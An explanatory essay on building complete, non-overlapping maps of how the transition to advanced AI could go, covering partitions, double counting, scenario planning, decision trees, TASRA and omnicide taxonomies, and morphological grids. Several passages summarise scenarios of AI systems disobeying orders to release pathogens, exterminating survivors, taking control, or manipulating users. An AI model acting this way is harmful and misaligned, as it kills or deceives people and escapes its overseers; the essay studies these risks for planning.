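# How to build and check a complete, non-overlapping map of the ways the transition to advanced AI could go

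## What a complete and non-overlapping map is

The transition to advanced AI is the change from today's world to one that artificial intelligence has altered as deeply as farming or industry once did. Planners in governments, AI companies and research institutes often start by sorting the ways it could go into a handful of categories, such as AI making most people rich, a dictator using it to stay in power for good, or AI systems slipping out of human control. Such a set of categories is a map of the transition. Some maps leave out whole kinds of possible futures or put the same future in two categories. Either fault can mislead anyone who assigns probabilities to the categories or bases a plan on them.

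A complete and non-overlapping map is a partition, a term from set theory. It divides all the possibilities into parts, called cells, so that exactly one cell turns out true. The cells must be exhaustive, meaning every possible future falls into at least one, and mutually exclusive, meaning no possible future falls into more than one.

The categories "home win", "away win" and "draw" form a partition of the results of completed football matches. A match abandoned because of fog is a gap, meaning a possibility that no category covers. The usual repair is to add a residual cell, a fourth category for anything else that might happen. If someone also adds "high-scoring match" to the list, a 4–3 home win belongs to two categories, and a residual cell can't fix that overlap.

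Official statisticians work to the same standard. According to a United Nations glossary, a good classification puts each member of a population into one category "without duplication or omission". Guidelines from the United Nations (2013) add that the categories must exhaust "the population of interest", so somebody has to define that population. Practice is looser. One classification of statistical work, which the United Nations (2022) discussed at a meeting of experts, has the usual residual category ("Demographic and social statistics, n.e.c.", for "not elsewhere classified"), but a note admits that its parts are "not fully mutually exclusive" and that users may decide for themselves where an item goes. Such overlap is tolerable in a filing system but would not be in a table of probabilities.

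Gaps in a map of AI futures are easy to miss. For example, a map of the world on 1 January 2050 might have four categories: humanity is extinct; people are alive but AI systems hold final power over them; one human dictator holds final power over the whole world; people are alive and every country is a democracy. No future fits more than one category, but the map leaves out a world like today's, in which democracies and dictatorships exist side by side. Adding a fifth category, "none of the above", makes the map complete. But that category would contain this ordinary future, which is a good reason to split it further.

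### Why a map needs a threshold and a date

"Advanced AI" has no agreed meaning. The closest to a standard term is "transformative AI", but in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of it and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One of these, which Holden Karnofsky gave in 2016, is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", which leaves open in what respect the transition must be comparable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels, each of which requires a practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution.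 The transition in its full sense is the radical level, though a map-maker may have good reasons to choose a lower one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three events that people tend to run together. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It later enters widely used products and workflows, and later still begins to have measurable effects, at scale, on productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are dating different events. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, but Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may not repeat that delay,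 since software spreads almost instantly.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast date depends on the threshold chosen for advanced AI. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Neither date is a good guide to current opinion. By early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was about 2033, for a target easier than many common definitions. But the median dates for the two thresholds were 69 years apart within a single survey, and a map that says only "after advanced AI arrives" could mean either threshold.

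A map needs thresholds precise enough that two people with the same facts would put the same world in the same cell. "Mass unemployment" is too vague unless it is defined by a specific unemployment rate.

The map also needs a date, because the same world can be rich and free in 2040, a dictatorship in 2055 and empty of people in 2090, and without a date it would belong in three cells. An event can replace the date, as in "ten years after the first AI system that can do most paid work", but the map then needs one more cell for worlds in which no such system appears.

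### Four things a map can divide

Even when a map has a threshold and a date, its categories will overlap if they are answers to different questions. A map-maker might be dividing at least four things.

- **Endpoints** are states of the world at a stated date or after a stated event, such as extinction or rule by AI systems.
- **Pathways** are the chains of events that lead to an endpoint: an arms race between two states, for example, then a hasty deployment, then a loss of control.
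- **Causes of harm** are the sources of the damage, such as misuse (people deliberately doing harm with AI) or an engineering mistake.
- **Background conditions** are the circumstances in which everything else happens. The speed of progress is one, and the number of companies at the frontier is another.

Every future has an endpoint, a pathway to it and a speed of progress. So an item that describes one of these will overlap with an item that describes another, unless the two contradict each other.

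A list with the categories "fast takeoff", "extinction" and "misuse" is neither complete nor non-overlapping. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to far more capable systems, and a fast one might take months. If AI improves that quickly and a terrorist group uses one of the new systems to design a virus that kills everyone, that future falls into all three categories. The overlap causes double counting, which is giving the same future weight in two or more categories. If AI instead improves slowly, nobody does much harm with it and life goes on, that future falls into none of the categories, so the list also has a gap.

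Mixed lists arise naturally because each item can be a sensible thing to worry about. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI scenarios, gives four examples of how AI could transform society without general intelligence: automation leads to mass unemployment; narrow AI ends energy scarcity and poverty; a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its regime extremely stable; and a malicious actor uses AI to spread a virus that kills nearly everyone. The group does not present these examples as a map, and they would not work as one because they overlap. A state could automate most work, leave its citizens without jobs and defeat its rivals, all within ten years, and that future would count as both the first example and the third.

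The remedy is to divide only one kind of thing, or to combine the kinds explicitly so that each cell has a value for every kind. The right choice depends on the map's purpose. Someone estimating the chance of catastrophe needs endpoints. Causes and pathways are more useful to a regulator deciding what to forbid, because a ban has to take effect before the endpoint is reached. Endpoints are the easiest of the four to keep separate. Causes are harder because one disaster can have several, as when a saboteur succeeds only because an engineer was careless.

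### What overlap costs

An example with invented numbers shows the damage. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI systems take control from people ("takeover"), a 15% chance that humanity dies out ("extinction"), and a 10% chance that both happen.

| Invented figures | Extinction | No extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| No takeover | 5% | 75% | 80% |
| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

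A reader who sees only the two headline figures may add them and conclude that the chance of disaster is 35%. The true figure is 25%. The worlds in which both things happen went into the sum twice, once under each heading, and one of those entries has to come out again. For any two events A and B, the inclusion-exclusion formula makes the correction:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here the chance of at least one disaster is 20% + 15% − 10% = 25%. A reader who believes it is 35% will also put the chance of avoiding both at 65%, when the forecaster's figures imply 75%.

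The correction requires the figure for "both". Without it, the two headline numbers are consistent with any chance of disaster from 20%, if extinction only comes with takeover, to 35%, if the two never occur together. Longer lists require many more of these figures. Three overlapping categories require four joint probabilities, one for each pair and one for all three together, and ten categories require 1,013. No forecaster will supply that many, and redrawing the categories so that they don't overlap is far less work. The four inner cells of the table (both, takeover only, extinction only, neither) are a partition, so we can add their probabilities without a correction.

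### What a partition gives and what it takes away

The probabilities in a complete, non-overlapping map sum to one, so a forecaster who raises the probability of one cell has to lower another and can be asked which. Two forecasters who disagree can compare their probabilities cell by cell to find where they differ. A planner can ask how a strategy would fare in each cell. The map also makes omissions visible, since a map-maker who gives the residual cell 30% is saying there is a 30% chance that none of the named cells describes the future.

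A complete and non-overlapping map has drawbacks. According to *statistical classification*, an entry in SNOMED International's glossary for a widely used medical vocabulary, giving each item only one place prevents double counting but requires arbitrary decisions about where some items go. Cells also tend to be coarse. "People are alive and in control" covers both a golden age and a fifty-year depression, and each attempt to separate them requires another threshold. A cell is also just a condition that a world meets or fails to meet, with no characters or plot, so people find it hard to remember or care about.

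It is easy to make a partition that hardly anyone could plan with. For example, "AI causes human extinction by 2100" and "AI does not cause human extinction by 2100" cover every possible outcome without overlapping.

### Scenario sets and forecasts

Many published collections of AI futures are not partitions and are not meant to be. They are scenario sets, which are small groups of described futures. The UK government, for example, states that its AI scenarios are not mutually exclusive. This convention is older than the interest in AI. For *Defining scenario* (2018), Spaniol and Rowland searched the scenario-planning literature for statements of what a scenario is, kept 77 definitions and counted the words in them. The resulting definition describes a plausible story about the future that belongs to a set whose members differ in meaningful ways and have "limited overlap", which still allows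 some overlap. The 26 most common terms include "plausible", "story" and "different", but none that means complete. The sample leans towards the school of planning that grew up around the oil company Shell, so definitions from other schools may be stricter.

The word "scenario" came from the film business. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at RAND, needed a name for his hypothetical stories, and the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it. In the account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, Kahn liked the word because it emphasized making a story more than forecasting. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and insisted that it is "not used as a predictive device". It was meant to make analysts consider a wider range of possibilities and work through details they would otherwise skip. Kahn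 also conceded, in a parenthesis, that scenarios may do "little or nothing" for the possibilities they do not focus on, which is the gap problem, but he did not address it.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and events can show it to be wrong. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) reports that in the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right but failed "when they are needed most", when the world stops behaving as it did before.

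Shell's first experiment with scenarios was, in effect, a partition. Its French company faced two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured national firms. This gave four scenarios, one for each combination of answers, with no overlap. Wack reports that they were little help with decisions, because they led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. This is one company's experience, reported by the man who went on to build the alternative, but it is still fair evidence that completeness does not make a map useful. It is weaker evidence against completeness itself, since Wack's complaint was that the planners had merely combined uncertainties that everyone could already see.

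Later scenarios moved steadily away from coverage. A second set, from the early 1970s, had one scenario of low economic growth and another of rising demand for coal and nuclear power, two things that could easily happen together. Managers found nothing in it to act on either. In 1972 the planners included a future they considered next to impossible, which needed three miracles to keep oil plentiful, to show managers how much their business-as-usual view took for granted. By then the planners aimed to change how managers saw the world, and an unbelievable story could do that as well as a believable one.

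Shell also came to use fewer scenarios in each set. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, record in their history *Living in the Futures* that Wack at first let his team consider any logically possible scenario, then decided that this produced too many. Early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the norm was two. Two scenarios are easy to remember, but nobody would expect them to cover every possible future for the world's energy.

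Shell now tells readers that its scenarios are "absolutely not predictions" and that all of them are likely to be wrong in one way or another. That is reasonable for a set of scenarios, but it would be a contradiction for a partition, because one of the cells has to be right.

Planners for AI have reason to combine the three tools. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to help structure scenarios, and to prepare for the scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, much as defence planners prepare for a war they think unlikely. This is sensible advice about which futures deserve a plan, but it doesn't cover how likely the other futures are. Suppose, to invent another figure, that three well-chosen scenarios fall in cells with a combined probability of 40%. The plan may be excellent in all three, but the planner still has to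 decide what to do about the other 60%.

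## Dividing futures with yes-or-no questions

A planner with three good scenarios and an unexamined 60% can also work from the other direction, starting with all possible futures and splitting them with yes-or-no questions. The futures for which the answer is "yes" go on one branch, and every other future goes on a second. The planner can then split either branch the same way, for as long as another split seems worthwhile. The resulting diagram is a decision tree, and the ends of its branches are the cells.

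Take the faulty map of 2050, which had no place for a world like today's. As a tree, it consists of four questions about the state of the world on 1 January 2050:

1. Is anyone alive? If not, the future belongs in the extinction cell and the questions stop.
2. Do AI systems hold final power over people? If so, it belongs under rule by AI.
3. Does one human being hold final power over the whole world? If so, it is a world dictatorship.
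4. Is every country a democracy? If so, it is universal democracy. If not, it goes into a fifth cell.

A world like today's goes into the fifth cell. Nobody had to think of that cell in advance, because both answers to the last question must lead to a cell.

Splitting cells with yes-or-no questions always produces a partition. Before the first question, a single cell contains every future, which is trivially a partition. A question with a yes-or-no answer for each future in a cell splits that cell into two that share no members and together hold everything the old cell held. Each split therefore turns a partition into a finer one. Each split also adds exactly one cell, so four questions in a row, each splitting one cell, produce five cells.

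The second branch has to be "not yes" rather than "no", because "no" often assumes something. Answering "no" to "Did the developers intend the harm?" assumes that there were developers and that they didn't intend it. If the harm came from the interaction of forty companies' software, there may be no "developers" in the relevant sense, so neither "yes" nor "no" fits, but "not yes" still covers the case.

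The proof also depends on the sharp thresholds and fixed date that every map needs, and each question has to be about one thing. "Is the government democratic?" has no single answer, because the world has about two hundred governments.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two related diagrams that safety engineers use. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure and traces it back to its causes, which are connected by AND and OR gates. The event tree gives a partition because each accident follows one path. A fault tree generally doesn't, because two causes under an OR gate can both be present, such as a broken pump and a sleeping operator.

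### Sorting harms by who is accountable

In *TASRA* ("Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), Critch and Russell (2023) built a tree for harms that AI does to whole societies. They cite fault trees as their model because engineers use them to make sure they have covered every possible failure, but their diagram has one path per case, so it works more like an event tree. In a forum post announcing the paper, Critch (2023) hoped it would make a good case for "using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks", an approach he thought people outside his online community often saw no value in.

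For Critch and Russell, a complete taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They point out that sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month gives two cells that cover every harm but teach us nothing. They therefore asked about accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

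The tree begins with the condition that AI technology has caused society-scale harm. Five questions about the technology's creators follow, and the first answer that isn't "yes" determines the type.

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is not "yes" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many firms set off a market crash |
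| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a firm generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | A firm keeps a harmful product because it is profitable |
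| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Terrorists build an AI system to carry out attacks |
| ("Yes" to all five) | 6. State weaponization | A government uses AI weapons in a war |

In the paper's story about the email assistant, a company with over a billion users releases a tool that drafts replies and privately explains its reasoning to the user. The tool learns from which drafts people send, and they send more when the explanation has made them nervous about offending someone. After some years, a large part of the population is anxious and easily offended. One company built the tool and expected it to matter, so the first two answers are "yes". The company did not expect a substantial risk, so the harm is Type 3. If its managers had seen the danger and carried on for the money, it would be Type 4.

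Type 1 is the most useful part of the tree. Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive. They contrast their tree with a 2015 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which they judged incomplete because it presumed that a system's creators share one intention. In their longest story, which belongs to Type 1, competing firms automate their management and then trade mostly with other automated firms. Eventually a "production web" of companies runs without people and uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and no single firm is to blame. This is fair evidence that asking for the "not yes" branch directs attention to cases that a list of culprits would miss. The danger was not a new discovery, since Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already made uncoordinated development the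 first category of an earlier tree.

Critch and Russell illustrate criminal weaponization (Type 5) with delivery-drone software that somebody repurposes to carry explosives. But the tree's questions are about a system's creators, and the creators of the delivery software intended no harm. Anyone who follows the questions literally will stop at Type 2 or Type 3, depending on how much impact the creators expected. The paper itself lists an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as an example of Type 2. The tree needs a rule such as "whoever modifies a system counts as its creator". The name of Type 5 is also too narrow for its branch, which contains everyone who intends harm and isn't acting for a state. A militia that programs drones to defend its town against an invading army would fall under Type 5 whether or not it was breaking the law.

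A more basic limit is that TASRA divides harms, and one future can contain many harms. The same future could include a Type 1 market crash in 2031 and a Type 6 drone war in 2040. Sorting futures with these questions therefore requires choosing one harm per future, perhaps the first to pass some threshold or the one that kills the most people. It also requires another cell for futures in which AI never does harm on that scale.

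### Sorting mass death by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, avoid most of that difficulty by studying omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, which can hardly happen twice. They wrote partly to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction. They believe that preventing omnicide requires many people to know that it is plausible, and to know that others know it too. A complete list helps because humanity must prevent every kind of omnicide to survive, and each kind calls for different measures.

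The first question is whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If not, it is unintentional omnicide. If so, the next question is whether the intent belonged to states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems. The resulting five categories are exhaustive, at least in theory, because any intent to kill must belong to someone or something on the list.

They are not mutually exclusive, because "who had the intent?" is not a yes-or-no question. A government and an AI system can both mean to kill. Critch and Tsimerman deal with this by putting each scenario into the earliest category that fits it, in the order unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. This is a first-match rule. It can turn any overlapping list into a partition, provided that the list ends with a cell for everything else. If the categories are A, B and C, the cells become:

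- A
- B but not A
- C but neither A nor B
- none of them

A first-match rule is the same as a chain of yes-or-no questions ("Is it A? If not, is it B?") laid out as a tree. TASRA also works this way.

Critch and Tsimerman's second rule classes an omnicide as intentional if someone means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which, they say, a murder that kills bystanders is still murder.

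This rule matters a great deal for wars. In their story about states, governments hand their border defences to fleets of millions of drones and program "red lines" that trigger an automatic attack. One violation sets off a response that crosses another line, leaders can't back down without looking weak, and the exchange grows until almost everyone is dead, which no government wanted. The story counts as omnicide by states because the states did intend to kill some people. It would be unintentional omnicide if the test were an intent to kill nearly everyone.

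The paper's other stories are harder to classify. The story about AI systems includes a world war between people who accept an AI government and people who reject it, in which "a large portion of humanity" dies. The AI systems later exterminate the survivors. People in that war meant to kill, and if any of the armies belonged to states, a strict reader could put the story under states. In the story about unintentional omnicide, most people starve after solar panels replace farms, but machines also kill some violent protesters on purpose. The paper's classifications are defensible if its rule counts only intent that led to the deaths of nearly everyone, as the rule's phrase "as a result" suggests. But each classification then depends on a judgement about which killings led to which others.

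### What happens when the categories change places

Suppose two states fight a limited war over an island, and each puts an AI system in command of its forces. Both governments order attacks on enemy troops. Both AI systems conclude that they can't win that way and, against orders, release pathogens meant to kill the other side's whole population. The pathogens spread and almost everyone dies.

There was an intent to kill, so this isn't unintentional omnicide. The next category is omnicide by states. The case fits there because the governments intended to kill soldiers and the war they began led to everything else, so the sorting stops. If AI came first among the four intentional categories, the same war would be classified as omnicide by AI, because the AI systems also intended to kill.

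The order of the questions can have a large effect on the size of the categories. Each of the four possible holders of intent (states, institutions, individuals and AI) either had it or didn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In one of them, the unintentional cell, nobody had the intent. With states first, eight of the remaining fifteen combinations count as omnicide by states, four go to institutions, two to individuals, and only one to AI, the case in which no human meant to kill anyone. Reversing the order gives AI eight combinations and states one. The combinations are not equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities, but the category in last place always gets the fewest combinations.

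An invented example of 100 equally likely omnicide scenarios shows the same effect. In 30 of them, nobody intended to kill. Only states intended to in 20, only AI systems in 15, and both states and AI systems in 25. In the remaining 10, only institutions or individuals intended to.

| Invented figures | States before AI | AI before states |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 30 | 30 |
| States | 45 | 20 |
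| Institutions or individuals | 10 | 10 |
| AI | 15 | 40 |

Both columns describe the same 100 events, but a reader of the middle column would probably put money into preventing wars, while a reader of the right-hand column would probably put it into controlling AI systems. A map-maker can avoid this problem by giving the 25 mixed cases their own cell, though this makes the list longer.

American crime statistics show how a first-match rule affects real data. For decades the FBI told police to report only the most serious offence in each incident, using a fixed order that began with murder and ended with motor vehicle theft. If someone robbed and then murdered a victim, the robbery was not counted. The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) compares this rule with a newer system that records up to ten offences per incident. Under the old rule, murder lost no cases, while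 motor vehicle theft lost 13,716, and its total rises by 4.5% without the rule. Rank isn't the only influence, since rape comes second but still rises by 2.2%, more than the lower-ranked robbery and aggravated assault. All of these changes are small because only 11.6% of incidents involved more than one offence. An event that killed nearly everyone on Earth would probably involve many more actors than a typical crime, so the order should matter more there.

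The order of the questions can also change what a category's name means. Critch and Krueger's earlier tree covers AI that humanity could neither stop nor survive. It has one category for developers who failed to recognize that their system would be unstoppable, and a later one for developers who failed to recognize that it was "misaligned", meaning that humans could not survive it. Developers who made both mistakes go into the earlier category. So "unrecognized misalignment" contains only cases in which the developers knew their system would be unstoppable but didn't recognize that people could not survive it. Critch and Krueger also argue that the first mistake makes the second more likely, which suggests that many ordinary cases of unrecognized misalignment will fall into the earlier category.

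The order of the questions does no harm when only the total matters. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive AI, including that the science proves too hard and that governments ban the research. Both could be true if governments banned research that would have failed anyway. They argue that it makes no difference which heading such a future goes under, because they want the overall chance of survival and can estimate each way on the supposition that the earlier ones failed. They are right about the overall chance, but anyone using their figures to decide whether a ban was worth pursuing would need to know which heading included the overlap.

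### Where the questions fail

"Was it deliberate?" is a poor question for dividing futures sharply, because people's moral views seem to affect what they call intentional. In an experiment in Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), subjects judged a company chairman who approves a programme to make money, knowing that it will have a side effect he doesn't care about. When the side effect harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when the side effect was a benefit, 23% said he had helped intentionally.

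The chairman who does harm closely matches TASRA's Type 4, in which a creator foresees damage and allows it for profit. Critch and Russell want the answer to "Did they intend the AI to harm anyone?" to be "no" in such a case. Someone sorting cases who thinks like most of Knobe's subjects might answer "yes" and put a polluting company under criminal weaponization. Knobe's question used "intentionally" rather than "intend", so the two questions don't match exactly, but two people who disagree about blame could easily sort the same case differently. A question about something observable would work better, such as whether anyone ordered an attack on people or programmed a system to carry one out.

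"Caused by AI" is no clearer. Critch and Krueger consider a case where System A builds System B, and System B makes the Earth unlivable. They ask whether System A brought that about. They leave the definition of "bring about" open, but note that any scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions needs a definition. It is also unclear whether AI caused a pandemic if the people who made it used a chatbot to summarize a few papers. "Almost all humans" needs a number as well. An event that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million people alive, and careful readers could disagree about whether that was omnicide.

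Even when the questions are precise, the cases in a "not yes" branch may have nothing in common except that something is not true of them. Critch and Tsimerman divide intentional omnicide into four categories but keep unintentional omnicide as one. Their example is slow starvation in an economy run by machines, but the category would also include a laboratory accident with a virus that AI designed and a failed attempt by an AI system to cool the climate. The starvation would take years and no single party would be responsible, while the laboratory accident might take weeks and begin in one building. It is hard to think of a policy that would prevent both. TASRA's Type 1 is just as mixed, since it includes both the production web that threatens all human life and a hiring algorithm that keeps innocent people out of work.

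Further splitting would separate these cases, and TASRA has suitable questions. Its first four types cover harms that the AI's creators did not intend, and are divided by whether one group was accountable, whether that group expected a major impact, and whether it expected a substantial risk. Asking the same questions about unintentional omnicides would replace one cell with four, making eight in all. The starvation story would then fall under diffusion of responsibility, and the laboratory accident would fall in a different cell if one team built the AI that designed the virus.

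Further splitting cannot recover a future that the map-maker excluded at the start. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. That limit is reasonable for a paper about killing, but it means their claim to be exhaustive covers only omnicide. Humanity could still die out in a world that prevented all five kinds. Critch and Krueger likewise set aside extinction that is "somehow willful", in which humanity could have saved itself at every point but never did.

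Falling births also cause a problem for any map that describes the world at a fixed date. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, which happens only when the last person has died. If the last child is born in 2070, a map of the world in 2100 will put that future under "people are alive", along with futures in which humanity flourishes for another million years. A map-maker who cares about the difference can add a question on that branch about whether anyone has been born in the past twenty years.

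## Dividing futures with a grid of dimensions

To build a grid, the map-maker chooses several dimensions, such as the speed of AI progress and relations between the leading states, lists the values each can take, and makes a cell for every combination. The order of the dimensions doesn't affect which category a future falls into, whereas the order of the questions in a tree can. For example, if "states intended to kill" and "AI systems intended to kill" are two yes-or-no dimensions, a war in which both intended to kill has its own cell.

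A combination with one value from each dimension is a configuration. Morphological analysis means listing every configuration and then removing the ones that could not occur. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astronomer who died in 1974, developed the general method, used it on problems from astronomy to technological forecasting, and called it "totality research". Planners have since applied it to AI. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes Zwicky's procedure in five steps:

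1. State the problem as exactly as possible.
2. Choose the dimensions and give each an exhaustive and mutually exclusive set of values.
3. List every configuration.
4. Judge, pair by pair, whether values from different dimensions can hold together, and remove every configuration that contains an impossible pair. This is the consistency check.
5. Study the configurations that survive and select the useful ones.

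The full grid is a partition only if each dimension is one. Every future then has exactly one value in each dimension, and so belongs to exactly one configuration. If the speed of progress can only be "fast" or "slow", a future in which progress stops has no cell in the grid. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, recommends adding a value such as "none of the above" when the listed values don't cover every case.

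Some published grids were not meant to be partitions. Ritchey's overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), distinguishes dimensions whose values are mutually exclusive from dimensions in which several values can hold at once, and reports that most models of policy problems mix the two. To get a partition, a map-maker can turn each overlapping value into its own yes-or-no dimension.

### Why planners judge pairs

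The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values. With N dimensions that have v₁, v₂, … and v_N values:

Configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

Pairs to judge = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every pair of dimensions i and j

The first number grows much faster than the second. Ritchey gives these figures for dimensions with four values each:

| Dimensions | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
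|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 6 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

In the grid with six dimensions, each pair of values occurs in 256 configurations, so a single "impossible" removes all 256.

Checking pairs of values saves no work when the grid is small. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), a study of what Earth might look like in 1,000 years, combines two kinds of economy (scarcity or not), four kinds of politics (rule by one, by few, by all or by none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed). That makes 16 configurations but 20 pairs, so reading the configurations one by one would be quicker. The list of political systems also shows how hard it is to be exhaustive, because a country where only men can vote doesn't clearly fit any of the four.

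### Norway's security challenges

Iver Johansen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), applied the whole method with a small group of experts to prepare scenarios for a 2007 review of Norway's armed forces. They wanted a set of scenario classes that covered every external security challenge to the country without overlapping. The group asked who might threaten Norway, what that actor would want, how it would try to get it and what means it would need.

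| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor (4) | State; network; business enterprise; individual or group of individuals |
| Goal (4) | Regime change; political concessions; military exercise or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
| Method (8) | Military control of the entire territory; military control of parts of it; denying access to an area; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attack on infrastructure or population; economic force; criminality |
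| Means (6) | Large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other means |

There are 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations. The number of pairs to judge is (4 × 4) + (4 × 8) + (4 × 6) + (4 × 8) + (4 × 6) + (8 × 6) = 176. Twelve configurations passed the consistency check, and Johansen merged similar ones into six classes.

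| Class | Surviving configurations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of the territory with large-scale force |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses limited force to seize territory, deny access or attack infrastructure or people |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state makes a show of force or applies economic sanctions |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or people |
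| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for money |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state holds exercises or gathers intelligence |

The numbers add up to 12, and each remaining configuration belongs to exactly one class, so the classes partition the remaining configurations. Whether they also cover every security challenge to Norway depends on the lists of values and on the 756 configurations the group removed.

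The lists miss some cases, and some of their categories overlap. An attacker who wants revenge and makes no demands has none of the four goals. Johansen defines "criminality" as any violation of the law, which would include blowing up a power station, so it overlaps with "attack on infrastructure or population". He asks for as little overlap as possible rather than none, and he concedes that nobody can be certain that the grid covers every scenario.

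### Three reasons for removing a configuration

Ritchey divides exclusions into logical, empirical and normative ones, and each kind has a different effect on the completeness of a map.

A logical exclusion removes a pair of values that contradict each other by definition. In a 1990s Swedish study of bomb shelters, one dimension was where to build and another was the aim of the policy. "Only the largest cities" contradicts "everyone gets the same quality of shelter". Removing the cells that contain such a pair loses no possible futures, because no event could make both values true.

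Empirical exclusions depend on what we know about the world. A study of disasters in Japan paired types of hazard with ways to reduce the risk, and crossed out preventing earthquakes because nobody can do it, though Ritchey adds "yet". A map with such an exclusion is complete only while the judgement behind it holds, and that judgement can rest on technology, budgets or alliances, all of which change. Someone who reuses the map ten years later may never learn why some cells are missing.

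Normative exclusions remove what people consider wrong or unwise. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment for chemical accidents without the training to use it. They agreed that this was possible but thought it was bad policy. The exclusion makes sense in a model of what a rescue service should do, but it leaves a gap in a map of what could happen, because governments sometimes buy equipment that nobody is trained to use.

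Removing a possible configuration is worse than keeping an impossible one, because it leaves a gap in the map, while keeping an impossible one only adds a harmless empty cell. Ritchey's software has a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely, and users can add a "wild card" flag for pairs that new technology might allow. A map-maker who still wants a short list can move the doubtful configurations into a residual cell instead of deleting them.

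Ritchey finds that most grids keep between 1% and 10% of their configurations, and that models of the distant future often keep far more, because it is hard to be confident about what can't happen. The Norwegian study kept 1.6%.

### The conquest that the planners ruled out

The most consequential empirical exclusion in the Norwegian study was another state taking military control of the entire country. The group judged that Russia was the only candidate, and they thought it lacked the capacity, given the size of the force, the time it would take to assemble, and the ability of Norway and NATO to put defenders in place. They also removed regime change, reasoning that it requires control of the whole territory.

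The study was meant to help decide what forces Norway needs, but it left out a full invasion partly because Norwegian and allied forces would stop it. If planners cut those forces because no scenario required them, that reason would no longer hold. A map of AI futures has the same flaw if it leaves out a loss of control because safeguards would prevent it, when the map's readers are about to decide whether to fund those safeguards.

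The group also treated attempts that would fail as if they could not happen. "Goal" in this grid means what an actor wants, and an actor can want something it can't get. Russian forces advanced on Kyiv in February 2022 but had to withdraw within weeks. A Norwegian planner in 2006 who thought such an attack on Oslo would fail might have been right, but Norway would still have had to fight it. Regime change also doesn't always require an occupation, since a foreign state can support a coup.

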